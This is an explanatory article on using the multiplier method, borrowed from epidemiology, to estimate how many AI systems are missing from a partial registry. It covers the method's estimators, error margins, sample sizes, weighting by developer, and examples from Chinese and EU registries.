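# Using the multiplier method to estimate unregistered AI systems from a partial registry and a survey of developers

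## What the multiplier method does and why AI registries invite it

The multiplier method estimates the size of a group when nobody can list all its members. It uses a survey to estimate what share of the group appears on a known list, then divides the number of members on that list by that share. Epidemiologists have used the method since the 1970s, first for heroin users and later for groups at high risk of HIV.

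Suppose a national registry lists 60 AI systems, and the regulator suspects that some developers have not registered theirs. Researchers survey developers, who report that 60 per cent of their systems are on the registry. If that percentage holds for all systems, then about 100 exist and about 40 are missing from the registry. The number of systems listed is the registry count, and the survey's percentage is the registered share. The multiplier is one divided by that share, here about 1.67.

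The researchers could estimate the 40 missing systems without finding them all. Their survey might have covered only 50 systems, 30 of them registered. That would give them the proportion registered, which they could combine with the registry count to estimate the total. Without the registry count, 30 out of 50 would be equally likely in a country with 100 systems and in one with 10,000.

Statisticians call a group like this a hidden population, meaning one that has no complete list and that nobody can count directly. Drug injectors are the usual example. Surveying a random sample of the public works badly for them because injecting is rare and illegal, and injectors are hard to reach. Martin Frischer's chapter in *Estimating the Prevalence of Problem Drug Use in Europe*, a 1997 monograph from the European Union's drug-monitoring agency (EMCDDA), describes a 1990 West German survey. Researchers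 drew 31,363 people from the residents' register, and 19,208 of them answered. About 0.04 per cent reported heavy drug use with injecting, which scales up to roughly 10,000 injectors nationally. Yet West Germany recorded 2,100 drug-related deaths in 1991. If 2 to 3 per cent of injectors die each year, as the analysts assumed, there were 70,000 to 105,000 of them. Frischer used the higher figures to correct the survey but cautioned that this kind of correction still needed validation.

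### From drug deaths to HIV surveys

The multiplier method originally estimated the number of drug users by dividing deaths by a death rate. The list is the register of deaths, and the share is the proportion of users who die in a year. Michael Baden, a New York medical examiner, used the method in the early 1970s. He took the city's annual drug-related deaths and assumed that they represented 0.5 per cent of active heroin users, a rate taken from a follow-up study of addicts in treatment. In 1973, the researchers Dupont and Piemme applied the New York rate to Washington, DC. The city had 75 heroin-related deaths, which at 0.5 per cent gave 15,000 users. They added the addicts already in treatment and arrived at 17,700.

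They could also check the result against capture-recapture, a related technique that estimates a population's size by matching members across two or more incomplete lists and measuring the overlap. It gave 19,900 and 20,400, but the close agreement with the multiplier result depended heavily on which death rate the researchers borrowed. The New York rate rested on a single year of observation, and European studies from 1970 to 1990 mostly found annual death rates of 1 to 2 per cent. At 1 per cent, the same 75 deaths would have implied 7,500 users.

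Other analysts replaced deaths with treatment records or arrests. Guidelines issued in 2004 by the same agency, now called EUDA, give a Dutch example. Treatment services recorded 18,859 problem opiate users in 1996. Research in Amsterdam and Rotterdam put the share of users in treatment at 70 per cent, and since nobody had figures for the rest of the country, the analysts allowed a range of 65 to 75 per cent, which gave a national total between 25,145 and 29,014. The total varies by about 15 per cent across that range, but the number of users outside treatment varies much more, from 6,286 to 10,155. A regulator who wants to know how many AI systems are unregistered needs the equivalent of this second, less certain figure.

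HIV programmes adopted the method because the groups they most need to reach are also hidden: people who inject drugs, sex workers, and men who have sex with men in places where the law or their neighbours would punish them. *From the Red Book to the Blue Book*, a short history by the health organisation FHI 360, dates its first joint manual with WHO and UNAIDS (the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS) to 2003. UNAIDS updated the manual in 2010, and the current survey guidelines include size estimation in their general advice. In *Summarizing methods for estimating population size for key populations*, Xu, Jing and colleagues (2022) screened 120 studies of such groups and found that the multiplier method was the most common, used in 26. They also concluded that the field has no gold standard.

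In HIV work the list usually comes from a clinic or outreach service. Where no suitable service exists, fieldworkers hand out a distinctive object, such as a key ring, and later ask survey respondents whether they received one. Some studies use the membership of a website or phone app. An AI registry would take the place of the clinic's records. WHO's *Estimating sizes of key populations* (2016) explains that the multiplier method uses the same general formula as capture-recapture but does not need to match named individuals. Respondents only have to say whether they used the service in a stated period. This would be useful for AI because a developer could say whether a system is on the registry without naming it. The guide also recommends adding the question to a survey that is already planned, which costs very little, and advises against running a survey only for the size estimate.

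Health authorities use the totals for routine administration. UNAIDS, which still lists service multipliers among the available methods in its 2026 monitoring guidance, wants size estimates to allocate resources and model the epidemic, and asks countries to produce them every five years. WHO adds advocacy, target setting and monitoring coverage, which is the number of people a programme has reached divided by the estimated size of the group. It also distinguishes uses by the accuracy they need. A rough figure is enough to persuade a ministry that a group exists and needs money, but planning services in a particular city requires a more precise one.

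### Four assumptions

The estimate is only right if four things hold, and the survey results alone will not reveal whether they do.

Every member of the population must have some chance of appearing in both sources. If the invented example also had 20 unregistered systems whose developers no survey could reach, the true total would be 120, but 60 per cent of surveyed systems would still be registered and the estimate would stay at 100. EUDA treats totals from treatment data as lower bounds because some users never come into contact with the treatment system. On the registry side, the problem is more one of interpretation. If the law exempts some systems from registration but the survey counts them, the gap between the total and the registry includes systems whose developers have done nothing wrong.

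Both sources must also use the same definitions and cover the same place and period. Mismatches have produced some very doubtful estimates. French analysts divided 8,720 national arrests of heroin and cocaine users in 1999 by an arrest rate of 5.8 per cent, and got 150,000 users. The rate came from three cities, Lens, Marseille and Toulouse. If police there arrested a larger share of users than police elsewhere, the national figure is too low. In Glasgow, drug-related deaths rose from 52 in 1992 to 102 in 1993, so an estimate based on a fixed death rate of 1 per cent rose from 5,200 injectors to 10,200 within a year. Researchers in the city thought it far more likely that users had begun mixing heroin with other drugs and were dying more often. Similar errors would arise for AI if the registry counted models while the survey counted products, or if this year's registry total were combined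 with survey answers about last year.

According to WHO, the method's main assumption is independence, meaning that being on the list does not change a member's chance of appearing in the survey. Its guide gives an example for capture-recapture using two lists of drug injectors, one from police arrests and one from rehabilitation centres. If the authorities send arrested people to rehabilitation, the referrals increase the overlap between the lists, and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate for AI systems would also be too low if the survey reached registered systems twice as easily as unregistered ones. In a country with 60 registered and 80 unregistered systems, the survey would show the same 60 per cent registered as before, and the regulator would report 40 missing systems instead of 80.

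The last requirement, which overlaps with independence, is that the survey sample represents the whole population. A sample with too many large companies biases the estimate only if large and small companies register at different rates, and the bias grows with the difference. Drug researchers had this problem with death rates, which were measured almost entirely among users in treatment. In Glasgow, only 15 per cent of injectors were in treatment at any point during 1990. If the other 85 per cent died at a lower rate, each death represented more users than the analysts assumed.

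The method assumes that developers answer the survey honestly. WHO lists false claims of having used a service among the causes of underestimates, and a developer who has ignored a legal duty to register has an obvious motive to falsely claim to have registered.

### Why a regulator would want the total

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued for compulsory registration because what policymakers knew about generative models was "entirely a function of what the relevant companies have chosen to disclose." Under their scheme, developers would report size, training methods, training data and known capabilities in confidence, and it would be unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. They expected most compliance to come from people who meant no harm, and thought registration would help to expose those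 who evaded it. But someone would still have to find the evaders, and the registry would not show how many there were. Any registry with such gaps, whatever it covers, supplies one of the two inputs the multiplier method needs.

The survey would directly give the regulator the compliance rate, which is the registered share of systems that ought to register. The total number of systems matters more for the enforcement budget, because a compliance rate of 60 per cent could leave 40 systems to find or 4,000, and these would need very different numbers of inspectors.

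Britain already produces both figures for vehicle tax. For the Department for Transport's *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* (2023), survey teams recorded the registration marks of passing vehicles at 269 roadside sites. The department estimated that only 1.3 per cent of vehicles in traffic were untaxed, but that there were still 498,000 untaxed vehicles in active stock. The precedent is imperfect because it concerns unpaid tax, not missing registration. The survey is also easier to run, because a roadside team can read a number plate without the owner's cooperation, whereas a survey of AI developers depends on their willingness to answer.

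A total also makes it possible to turn reports of harm into rates. Santoro's *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (April 2026) points out that a doubling of reported AI harms has at least four possible explanations. Systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. Nobody can tell these apart without a denominator, the number of opportunities for harm. Self-driving cars are the exception, because regulators know the miles driven and can calculate crashes per million miles.

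The incident databases support this. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents, systems that act through software tools. Somebody suffered real harm in 81 (24 per cent) of the 336 records where a generative system itself acted. The authors warn that this share reflects which events reach the public, and that their catalogue lacks the deployment figures needed to calculate a failure rate.

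An estimated total of AI systems would help a regulator calculate incident rates, but only up to a point. In the invented case, 12 harmful incidents in a year come to 0.20 per system if the regulator divides by the 60 on the registry, and 0.12 if it divides by the estimated 100. The second rate is better if the 12 incidents come from registered and unregistered systems alike, but it still counts a system with ten users the same as one with ten million. Santoro makes a similar point about hiring, where nearly every Fortune 500 company uses applicant-tracking software and the useful denominator would be the number of hiring decisions that AI actually shapes. Hospitals have at least three possible denominators: model outputs, recommendations to which a clinician responds, and patient encounters in which an AI system is active. Each gives a different rate for the same harms, so a regulator has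 to decide what to count before estimating how many are missing.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to use the multiplier method to count AI systems. The closest work is *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), which applies capture-recapture to the actions of AI agents and finds that the estimate can be badly wrong without any sign of it in the output.

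## The estimator, its margin of error and the sample it needs

The registered share is the registry count divided by the total, P = M/N. Turning that around gives the total, and subtracting the registry count gives the number of unregistered systems:

N = M/P

U = N − M = M(1 − P)/P

If P is the share of systems that are registered, there are (1 − P)/P unregistered systems for each registered one. This ratio is two-thirds when P is 60 per cent and one-nineteenth when P is 95 per cent.

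A regulator can count M but has to estimate P. If a survey covers n systems and x of them are registered, the estimated share is x/n and the estimated total is M × n/x.

### The same arithmetic as capture-recapture

Capture-recapture, which shares this formula, began as a way to count animals. Ecologists catch and mark a first batch, release it, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (Cheng, Eck and Crawford, 2019) gives the total as the size of the first batch times the size of the second, divided by the number in both. Here, the registered systems are the marked animals and the survey is the second catch.

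According to *On the estimation of population size*, capture-recapture treats both sources as random samples, while the multiplier method treats one of them as a fixed subgroup and models only whether sampled members of the population belong to it. The multiplier method therefore suits a registry, because registered systems are not a random sample. Their developers chose to register them or had to, and large companies with compliance departments may well dominate the list. Flynn and Gustafson (2025), in *Leveraging Relational Evidence*, confirm that the known subgroup need not be random as long as the survey represents the population.

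Capture-recapture researchers have relaxed their assumptions in the same direction. In *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) pair a random sample with a second source that can be "arbitrarily non-representative". They applied the design to breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Routine reports had picked up some recurrences, and staff reviewed the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients to estimate the total. The design can therefore use an unrepresentative registry, but it needs a high-quality random survey. The Atlanta researchers could sample from a complete list of patients, while a regulator looking for unregistered AI systems has no equivalent list.

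Where such a list exists, Doerfler and colleagues describe a more efficient estimator that does not use the registered share. If every system has a known chance of selection, the regulator divides the number of unregistered systems in the sample by that chance. Five unregistered systems in a one-in-ten sample would mean about 50 overall. The multiplier method works even when nobody knows what fraction of the population the survey has reached.

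### Why the estimate tends to come out high

Survey errors that put the registered share too low or too high do not cancel out when the registry count is divided by that share. Suppose the true share is 60 per cent, the registry lists 60 systems, and two equally likely surveys would find 50 and 70 per cent. The first gives a total of 120 and the second gives 86. Their average is 103, although only 100 systems exist. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. Because 1/P rises more steeply as the share P falls, an underestimate of the share adds more to the total than an equal overestimate removes.

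With a simple random sample, the bias is roughly (1 − P)/(nP) of the total. That is under 1 per cent for a share of 60 per cent and a sample of 100, but it grows quickly when the sample contains few registered systems. The statistician Douglas Chapman published the usual correction in 1951:

N = (M + 1)(n + 1)/(x + 1) − 1

With 60 systems on the registry and 30 registered out of 50 in the survey, Chapman's correction lowers the estimate from 100 to 99.4. Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker (2023), in *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation*, tested the correction on simulated populations of known size, with 20,000 repetitions of each. When the population was 100 and the two sources covered 50 and 20 per cent of it, the uncorrected estimates averaged 105.3 and the corrected ones 100.1. When each source covered 15 per cent, the uncorrected average rose to 146.2 and the corrected average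 fell to 92.3.

In that last case the sources were too small for the correction to work. Chapman's condition is that the product of the two source sizes, divided by N, must exceed the natural logarithm of N. For a registry and a survey, that product divided by N is the expected number of registered systems in the survey. It must be about five for a population of 100 and about nine for a population of 10,000. Most surveys would meet this condition for a whole country, but a regulator might also want separate figures for sectors such as medicine and finance. Hammond, Smith and van der Heijden (2025), in *Dual system estimation using mixed effects loglinear models*, warn that estimates for many small groups are biased when the samples are small. Small samples also make the estimates erratic. If a sector has six registered systems and two of the four systems in the survey are registered, the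 estimated total is 12. If three of the four were registered, the estimate would be 8, and if only one were, it would be 24.

### The margin of error

The usual margin of error comes from the delta method, which asks how much the estimate moves when each input moves slightly. A small change in M changes M/P by 1/P times as much, and a small change in P changes it by M/P² times as much, in the opposite direction. Squaring these factors and multiplying them by the variances of the two inputs gives:

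Var(N) ≈ Var(M)/P² + M² × Var(P)/P⁴

Analysts disagree about the first term. Fearon, Chabata and colleagues (2017), in *Sample Size Calculations for Population Size Estimation Studies Using Multiplier Methods*, treat the count as a Poisson variable, whose variance equals its mean. That is reasonable for clinic visits, since a different six months would have brought a different number of patients. Flynn and Gustafson treat the count as exact. With 60 registered systems, a share of 60 per cent and a simple random sample of 100, the standard error of the total is about 15 under the Poisson assumption and about 8 if the count is exact. A regulator who wants to know how many systems exist on a particular date can treat the registry count as exact if the registry has no duplicates or entries that do not belong there.

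If M is exact, U has the same standard error as N, because subtracting a fixed number adds no uncertainty. The variance of the estimated share is D × P(1 − P)/n, where D is the design effect, the factor by which the survey's variance exceeds that of a simple random sample of the same size. Putting this into the formula above and dividing by U gives the relative error of the number that the regulator cares about:

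standard error of U ÷ U ≈ √(D/(nP(1 − P)))

In two invented examples, the survey covers 100 systems and has a design effect of 1. In the first, the registry lists 60 systems and the survey gives a registered share of 60 per cent. The estimate is 40 unregistered systems with a standard error of about 8, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 24 to 56. In the second, the registry lists 950 systems and the survey gives a registered share of 95 per cent. The estimate is 50 unregistered systems with a standard error of about 23, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 5 to 95.

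These figures assume that the survey could pick the same system more than once. Without repeats, a survey of 100 systems in a country with only 100 would be a complete count with no sampling error. When a survey covers a large part of the population without repeats, analysts multiply the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), the finite population correction. In the smaller country, the correction would reduce the standard error of a survey of 50 different systems from 11.5 to 8.2. The survey would then be about as precise as one of 100 systems that allowed repeats.

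Published studies sometimes put the estimated population size into the formula where the survey size belongs, as *Exploration of the population size of men who have sex with men* did when it applied the multiplier method to users of a dating app in Hainan's colleges. This mistake makes the interval too narrow whenever the population is larger than the sample. In the invented registry of 950, it would cut the standard error from 23 to about 7.

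### A good registry makes the remainder hard to measure

The table holds the total at 1,000 systems and the survey at 100, and changes only the registered share. The registry of 950 gives the better estimate of the total, with a standard error of 2.3 per cent. But it gives a much worse estimate of the number of unregistered systems, because the regulator has to base it on the roughly five systems in the sample that are unregistered.

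| Registered share | Unregistered systems | Standard error | Relative error of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 80% | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 95% | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| 99% | 10 | 10 | 100% |

As registration improves, the absolute error shrinks, but the number of unregistered systems shrinks faster, so the relative error grows. To keep the relative error at 20 per cent, the regulator would need to survey about 90 different systems if 50 per cent were registered, 345 if 95 per cent were, and more than 700 if 99 per cent were. At 99 per cent, it would be surveying most of the country's systems to estimate the number unregistered, which would be only ten. A regulator in this position may do better to report an upper limit than a central estimate.

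Symmetric intervals are also misleading when the estimate rests on a few cases, because the true number could lie much further above the estimate than below it. Rivest and Yauck (2023), in *Small Sample Inference for Two-way Capture-Recapture Experiments*, reanalysed a study of an ant colony in which researchers had caught 642 different ants, only seven of them twice. The standard interval for the size of the colony was 3,470 to 15,316. Their method, which allows for the skew, gave 5,378 to 21,421. In another data set, which had 89 recaptures, the two methods gave nearly the same interval.

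For a registry, an easy remedy is to calculate the interval for the share of systems that are registered, then convert each end into a number of unregistered systems. If 95 out of 100 surveyed systems are registered, the exact binomial interval for the share is 88.7 to 98.4 per cent. With 950 systems on the registry, that means between 16 and 121 unregistered systems, whereas the symmetric formula gave 5 to 95.

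Flynn and Gustafson instead use simulation, drawing many plausible values of the share from a beta distribution based on the survey result and dividing the count by each one. Their distribution in effect adds one registered and one unregistered system to the sample. This makes little difference when the survey has found plenty of both, but with only five unregistered systems in the sample, it raises the average estimate from 50 to 60.

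In the extreme case, every surveyed system is registered. The estimated share is then 100 per cent, and the delta method gives zero unregistered systems with a standard error of zero, which is plainly too confident. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a small trial produces no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact upper limit. If the true unregistered share is q, the chance that n randomly chosen systems are all registered is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest share that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

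q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 20 systems in the sample are registered, the limit is 13.9 per cent. A registry of 60 could then be missing about 10 systems, and a registry of 950 more than 150. The regulator would need a sample of 59 systems, all registered, to bring the limit below 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent.

If the survey finds no registered systems at all, the formula divides by zero. Chapman's version still produces a number, but it means very little. With 60 systems on the registry and none in a sample of 20, it gives a total of 1,280. The interval that Rivest and Yauck propose is also still defined, but very wide.

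### Systems, not developers

The registry counts systems, so P has to be a share of systems. But a survey would normally go to developers, and it is easy to calculate the wrong share from their answers. Suppose that five developers, each with the same chance of selection, report the following.

| Developer | Systems | Registered | Share registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| B | 5 | 4 | 80% |
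| C | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The five developers together have 30 systems, of which 25 are registered. The registered share is therefore 83 per cent, and if the registry lists 250 systems, the estimated total is 300, of which 50 are unregistered. Averaging the five percentages in the last column would give a share of 43 per cent and a total of 586, with 336 unregistered. Asking developers only whether they had registered anything would also overestimate the total. Three of the five would say yes, giving a share of 60 per cent and a total of 417.

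The average in the last column gives developer E's single system as much weight as all 20 of developer A's. This doesn't matter if large and small developers register at the same rate, but here the largest developer registers everything and the smallest register nothing. Medical statisticians call this problem informative cluster size, and it affects trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, reanalysed one such trial and found that the odds ratio ranged from 1.38 to 1.83 depending on how they defined the treatment effect, including whether they averaged over patients or over clusters. *Saturation in G* (2026) explains that averaging over clusters makes sense when the question is about the typical cluster. A regulator could therefore correctly report that the average developer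 registers 43 per cent of its systems, but dividing the registry count by that figure would give the wrong total.

Pooling the systems is right only because the five developers were equally likely to be selected. Many business surveys include every large company but only a fraction of the small ones. If the survey had been certain to include developer A but had only a one-in-ten chance of including each of the others, each system from the other four would have to be counted ten times. The weighted figures would then be 70 registered systems out of 120, or 58 per cent, and the estimated total would rise to 429. Dividing by the chance of selection is a standard technique called the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which Cheng and colleagues describe.

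The simple average of developers' shares is correct in one design, where the survey selects developers in proportion to the number of systems they have. This selection already gives large developers extra weight, and pooling would count that weight twice. The survey team therefore needs to record how it selected each developer as well as what the developer answered. The weighting problem would be worse for a count of deployed model instances, which are likely to be spread far less evenly across developers than systems are.

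### Clustering and the design effect

Developer A's 20 answers also contain less information than 20 answers from unrelated developers. One legal department probably decided whether to register all of them, so once the survey knows about the first system it can almost guess the rest. Survey statisticians measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if systems from the same developer are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are always the same. When every developer contributes b systems, *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives the design effect as:

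D = 1 + ρ(b − 1)

With a correlation of 0.5, a survey of 100 systems from five developers has a design effect of 10.5 and is equivalent to fewer than 10 independent answers. A survey of 100 systems from 20 developers has a design effect of 3 and is equivalent to about 33. Contacting more developers is therefore usually better than asking the same ones about more systems. If all 20 systems in a survey belong to one company, finding that all 20 are registered is weak evidence of good compliance.

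Developers of very different sizes make matters worse. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* adds a term for this, with CV standing for the standard deviation of cluster size divided by its mean, and b now the mean size:

D = 1 + ((CV² + 1)b − 1)ρ

The five developers above have six systems each on average. If each had exactly six, a correlation of 0.5 would give a design effect of 3.5. With their actual sizes, the design effect is about 7.8, so the 30 systems give about as much information as four independent answers. The formula tends to overstate the sample needed when the analysis uses individual systems instead of averages for each developer, so it is a cautious guide for planning. Nobody has published a value of ρ for AI registration, so a regulator would have to estimate it from a pilot survey or plan for several values.

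### Choosing a sample size

The guidance from Fearon and colleagues covers surveys by respondent-driven sampling, in which participants recruit people they know and analysts weight the answers by how many people each participant knows. The first step is to choose an acceptable standard error for the share and calculate:

n = D × P(1 − P)/(standard error of P)²

Planners then reduce n if the population is small, put the resulting standard error into the delta-method formula, and check whether the interval for the total is narrow enough to be useful. They need a guess at P before the survey begins. For a registry, they could divide the current count by a low and a high estimate of the total.

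The table is based on a planned survey of sex workers in Harare, with an assumed population of 15,000. The list was a clinic's attendance record, and the planners could choose how far back to count. A longer period included more women, which raised the share. The first three columns come from the paper. The last column applies the formulas above to a survey of 1,500 women with a design effect of 3.

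| Period counted | Women attending | Share of 15,000 | 95% margin around 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 85 | 0.6% | ±16,800 |
| 3 months | 560 | 3.7% | ±6,500 |
| 6 months | 952 | 6.3% | ±4,900 |
| 12 months | 1,542 | 10.3% | ±3,800 |
| 24 months | 2,227 | 14.8% | ±3,100 |

With one month of records, the margin is larger than the estimate. The researchers chose a sample of 1,500 and six months of records rather than a longer period, because women might not remember accurately whether they had visited the clinic a year or two earlier. Even then, the interval runs from about 10,000 to 20,000. They generally advise making the share larger, either by counting over a longer period or by handing out more of the objects that respondents are later asked about.

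That advice works for the total, but it only partly carries over to a regulator who wants the unregistered number. Raising the registered share from 5 to 50 per cent makes both estimates more precise. Above 50 per cent, the estimate of the total keeps improving while the relative error of U gets worse. The regulator can plan directly for U by rearranging the earlier formula, with r as the relative error it is willing to accept:

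n = D/(r² × P(1 − P))

For a registered share of 80 per cent and a relative error of 20 per cent, a simple random sample from a large population must include 157 systems. A design effect of 3 raises this to 469.

The design effect is the least certain input. Fearon and colleagues used values from 2 to 4, in line with most reviews of respondent-driven surveys, but cautioned that the right value could be higher. Women who attend the same clinic may know and recruit one another, which makes clinic attendance cluster in the sample. Developers who meet through compliance work could also recruit one another. *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* cites simulations on 85 known networks in which the variance was typically 5 to 10 times that of simple random sampling, and the standard confidence intervals were too narrow. *Exploring the roles of men and masculinities in abortion and emergency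 contraception*, a protocol for a survey in Ghana, assumed a design effect of 10 for this reason and set a target of 789 men, compared with the 79 that a simple random sample would have needed.

A larger sample reduces only random error. If registered developers are also easier to survey, for example, the estimate will stay biased however many developers answer. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows how misleading the interval can be when the error is not random. It used Chapman's formula to estimate how often parts of a large computer-checked proof are used in other files, a number already known to be 74,660. The two sources overlapped in 12,025 cases, so the 95 per cent interval was narrow, from 90,654 to 91,930. The interval missed the true number by about 16,000 because the program that compared the sources had recorded false matches.

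## The registry count: what AI registries list and what counts as one system

Dividing M by P gives the right total only if each entry in the registry count is a different system that was running on the survey's reference date and fits the survey's definition of the population. Regulators don't keep registries for this purpose, so someone has to clean the list first by merging duplicate entries, removing systems that have closed or never belonged there, and setting a date for the count.

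The table uses the earlier example of an invented country with 100 systems, 60 of them registered. In every row, the survey estimate of the registered share is the correct 60 per cent, and only the registry count changes.

| State of the registry | Registry count | Estimated total | Estimated unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Six systems appear twice | 66 | 110 | 44 |
| Twelve closed systems remain on the list | 72 | 120 | 48 |
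| Five new registrations are not yet on the list | 55 | 92 | 37 |
| Developers file by family, so 60 systems fill 40 entries | 40 | 67 | 27 |

A percentage error in M causes the same percentage error in N and U. Six duplicates cause an error of about 10 per cent, and the family entries cause one of 33 per cent. For comparison, the standard error of U from a simple random sample of 100 systems was about 20 per cent.

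Closed systems can stay in the count if the survey covers them too. Suppose 12 registered and 20 unregistered systems closed during the year. Then 132 systems ran at some point in the year, 72 of them registered, and a survey covering the whole year would give a registered share of 54.5 per cent. Dividing 72 by that share gives 132, the correct total. The error in the table comes from combining a count for the whole year with a share for a single day.

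The missing new registrations are partly a problem of wording. A developer may call a system registered as soon as it submits the form, while the regulator counts it only after approval. The survey could ask whether the regulator had issued a registration number by the reference date.

### China's running totals

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, publishes running totals every two months. Its *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026) reported that 1,245 services had completed a national procedure called filing by 31 October 2026. Local offices keep a separate register of applications that call a filed model through an API (a software interface to the model) or by similar means, which had 955 entries.

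Earlier totals come from news services and policy trackers. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) covers the end of 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) covers February. Digital Policy Alert also reported the additions for March and April, which give the April totals below. The June and August figures come from the business news outlet Yicai's *988 Generative AI Services Filed by 30 June* (2026) and *124 More Generative AI Services Filed in July and August* (2026).

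| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The regulator calls these totals cumulative, and the 748 services from 2025 plus the 497 new ones it announced in the first ten months of 2026 add up to exactly 1,245. The regulator removed nothing from the total in that time, although the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) include a procedure for cancelling a filing. The October announcement mentions one changed entry and no cancellations. It seems unlikely that none of the services has closed in such a young market.

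If 10 per cent of the 1,245 filed services had closed, and a survey of live services found that 60 per cent had been filed, the uncorrected estimate would be 2,075 services, 830 of them unfiled. Removing the closed services would reduce these figures to about 1,868 and 747. Both percentages are invented, since nobody has published either figure.

The date of the count matters because the registers are growing quickly. Between the end of August and the end of October, filed services rose by 12 per cent and registered applications by 31 per cent. A researcher who divided October's count by a share measured in August would overstate August's total by the same percentages.

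Chinese developers may also be unsure which list a survey question refers to. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large Model Filing and Registration* describes a third list, for algorithms that recommend content to users, with its own forms and website. A company could have an algorithm on that list and still have to submit a filing for its chatbot. If asked only whether its product was "on the government register", the company might truthfully answer yes, and the estimate would be too low.

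Researchers can check some answers themselves, because the Cyberspace Administration requires generative AI applications that are already online to display the name and number of the filed or registered service they use. But an application that has never registered could display the number of the filed model it is built on. A researcher who mistook that number for the application's own would count an unregistered system as registered.

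### Exempt systems and systems in breach

Many systems are legally absent from China's registers. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a bank that builds an assistant for its own staff does not have to file it. Among the services the Measures do cover, Article 17 requires filing only for those with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society, a phrase that leaves some room for argument.

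Suppose 25 of the 40 unregistered systems in the invented country are exempt and the other 15 are unregistered illegally. A survey of all systems would still find 60 per cent registered, and the regulator would send inspectors to look for all 40. A survey that left out exempt systems would find 60 of 75 registered, or 80 per cent, which would give the correct estimate of 15 illegally unregistered systems.

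Exempt systems also need to be removed from the registry count, because cautious developers sometimes register systems that they could have left off. If six of the 60 registered systems were exempt, the count should be 54. With 15 unregistered systems, 69 systems would have a duty to register, and 78 per cent of them would be registered. Dividing 54 by that share gives the correct total of 69. If the six exempt systems stayed in the count, the estimate would be about 77 systems, with 17 unregistered.

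Developers can easily supply the necessary detail. Peking University's *Campus Large Model Project Registration Form* (2026) collects most of it with tick boxes. Staff say whether they are training a model from scratch, fine-tuning an existing one (training it further for a particular task) or building an application. They also give the project's stage and whether its users are the research team, a department, the whole campus or the public. For a fine-tuned model, they name the original and give its filing number, if it has one. A survey with similar questions could separate most exempt systems from those that should be registered.

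Enforcement figures are a poor substitute for this kind of survey. *AI Monthly*, a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree (2026), reports that a Chinese campaign launched in April 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in its first phase. That total does not show how many products lacked a required filing, because officials were also looking for weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. It also included websites, apps and agents. Comparing it with the 988 services filed by the end of June could therefore greatly overstate evasion.

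### Models, derived models and systems

Removing duplicates requires a rule for when two entries are the same thing. Four terms are useful here:

- A training run is one continuous use of compute to produce or substantially change a model's weights, the numbers that the model has learned.
- A model is the result of one large pre-training run, together with any later versions that the same developer makes from it.
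- A derived model is one that a different organisation makes by training an existing model further.
- A system is a product or service that uses one or more models.

Running copies of a model are a separate matter, and the registries described here do not list them.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a large model, fine-tunes it into three versions and offers all three in one app. A second company fine-tunes one of those versions for lawyers, using 2 per cent of the original compute, and sells it as another app. A third company builds an app on the developer's model without training anything. Together they carried out five training runs and produced one model, one derived model and three systems. A registry could reasonably list these as anything from one to five entries, and a survey that used a different unit would not match it.

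Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which apply to the EU's AI Act, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. Everything the original developer does afterwards, including fine-tuning, belongs to the same model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Another company that modifies the model creates a new one only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

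Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, another company would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP modifying it to create a new model. The original developer could use just as much on an upgrade and would still have only one model.

The Commission acknowledges that the rule is hard to apply when nobody outside the original developer knows how much compute it used. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach one-third. It also describes cases in which fine-tuning with far less compute quickly changed what a model could do. A count based on the one-third rule would leave out those models, though anyone worried about their capabilities would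 consider them new. The Commission's research arm was still working on the subject in October 2025, when it published studies on how to categorise models and account for changes in their behaviour, according to *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (MLex, 2025).

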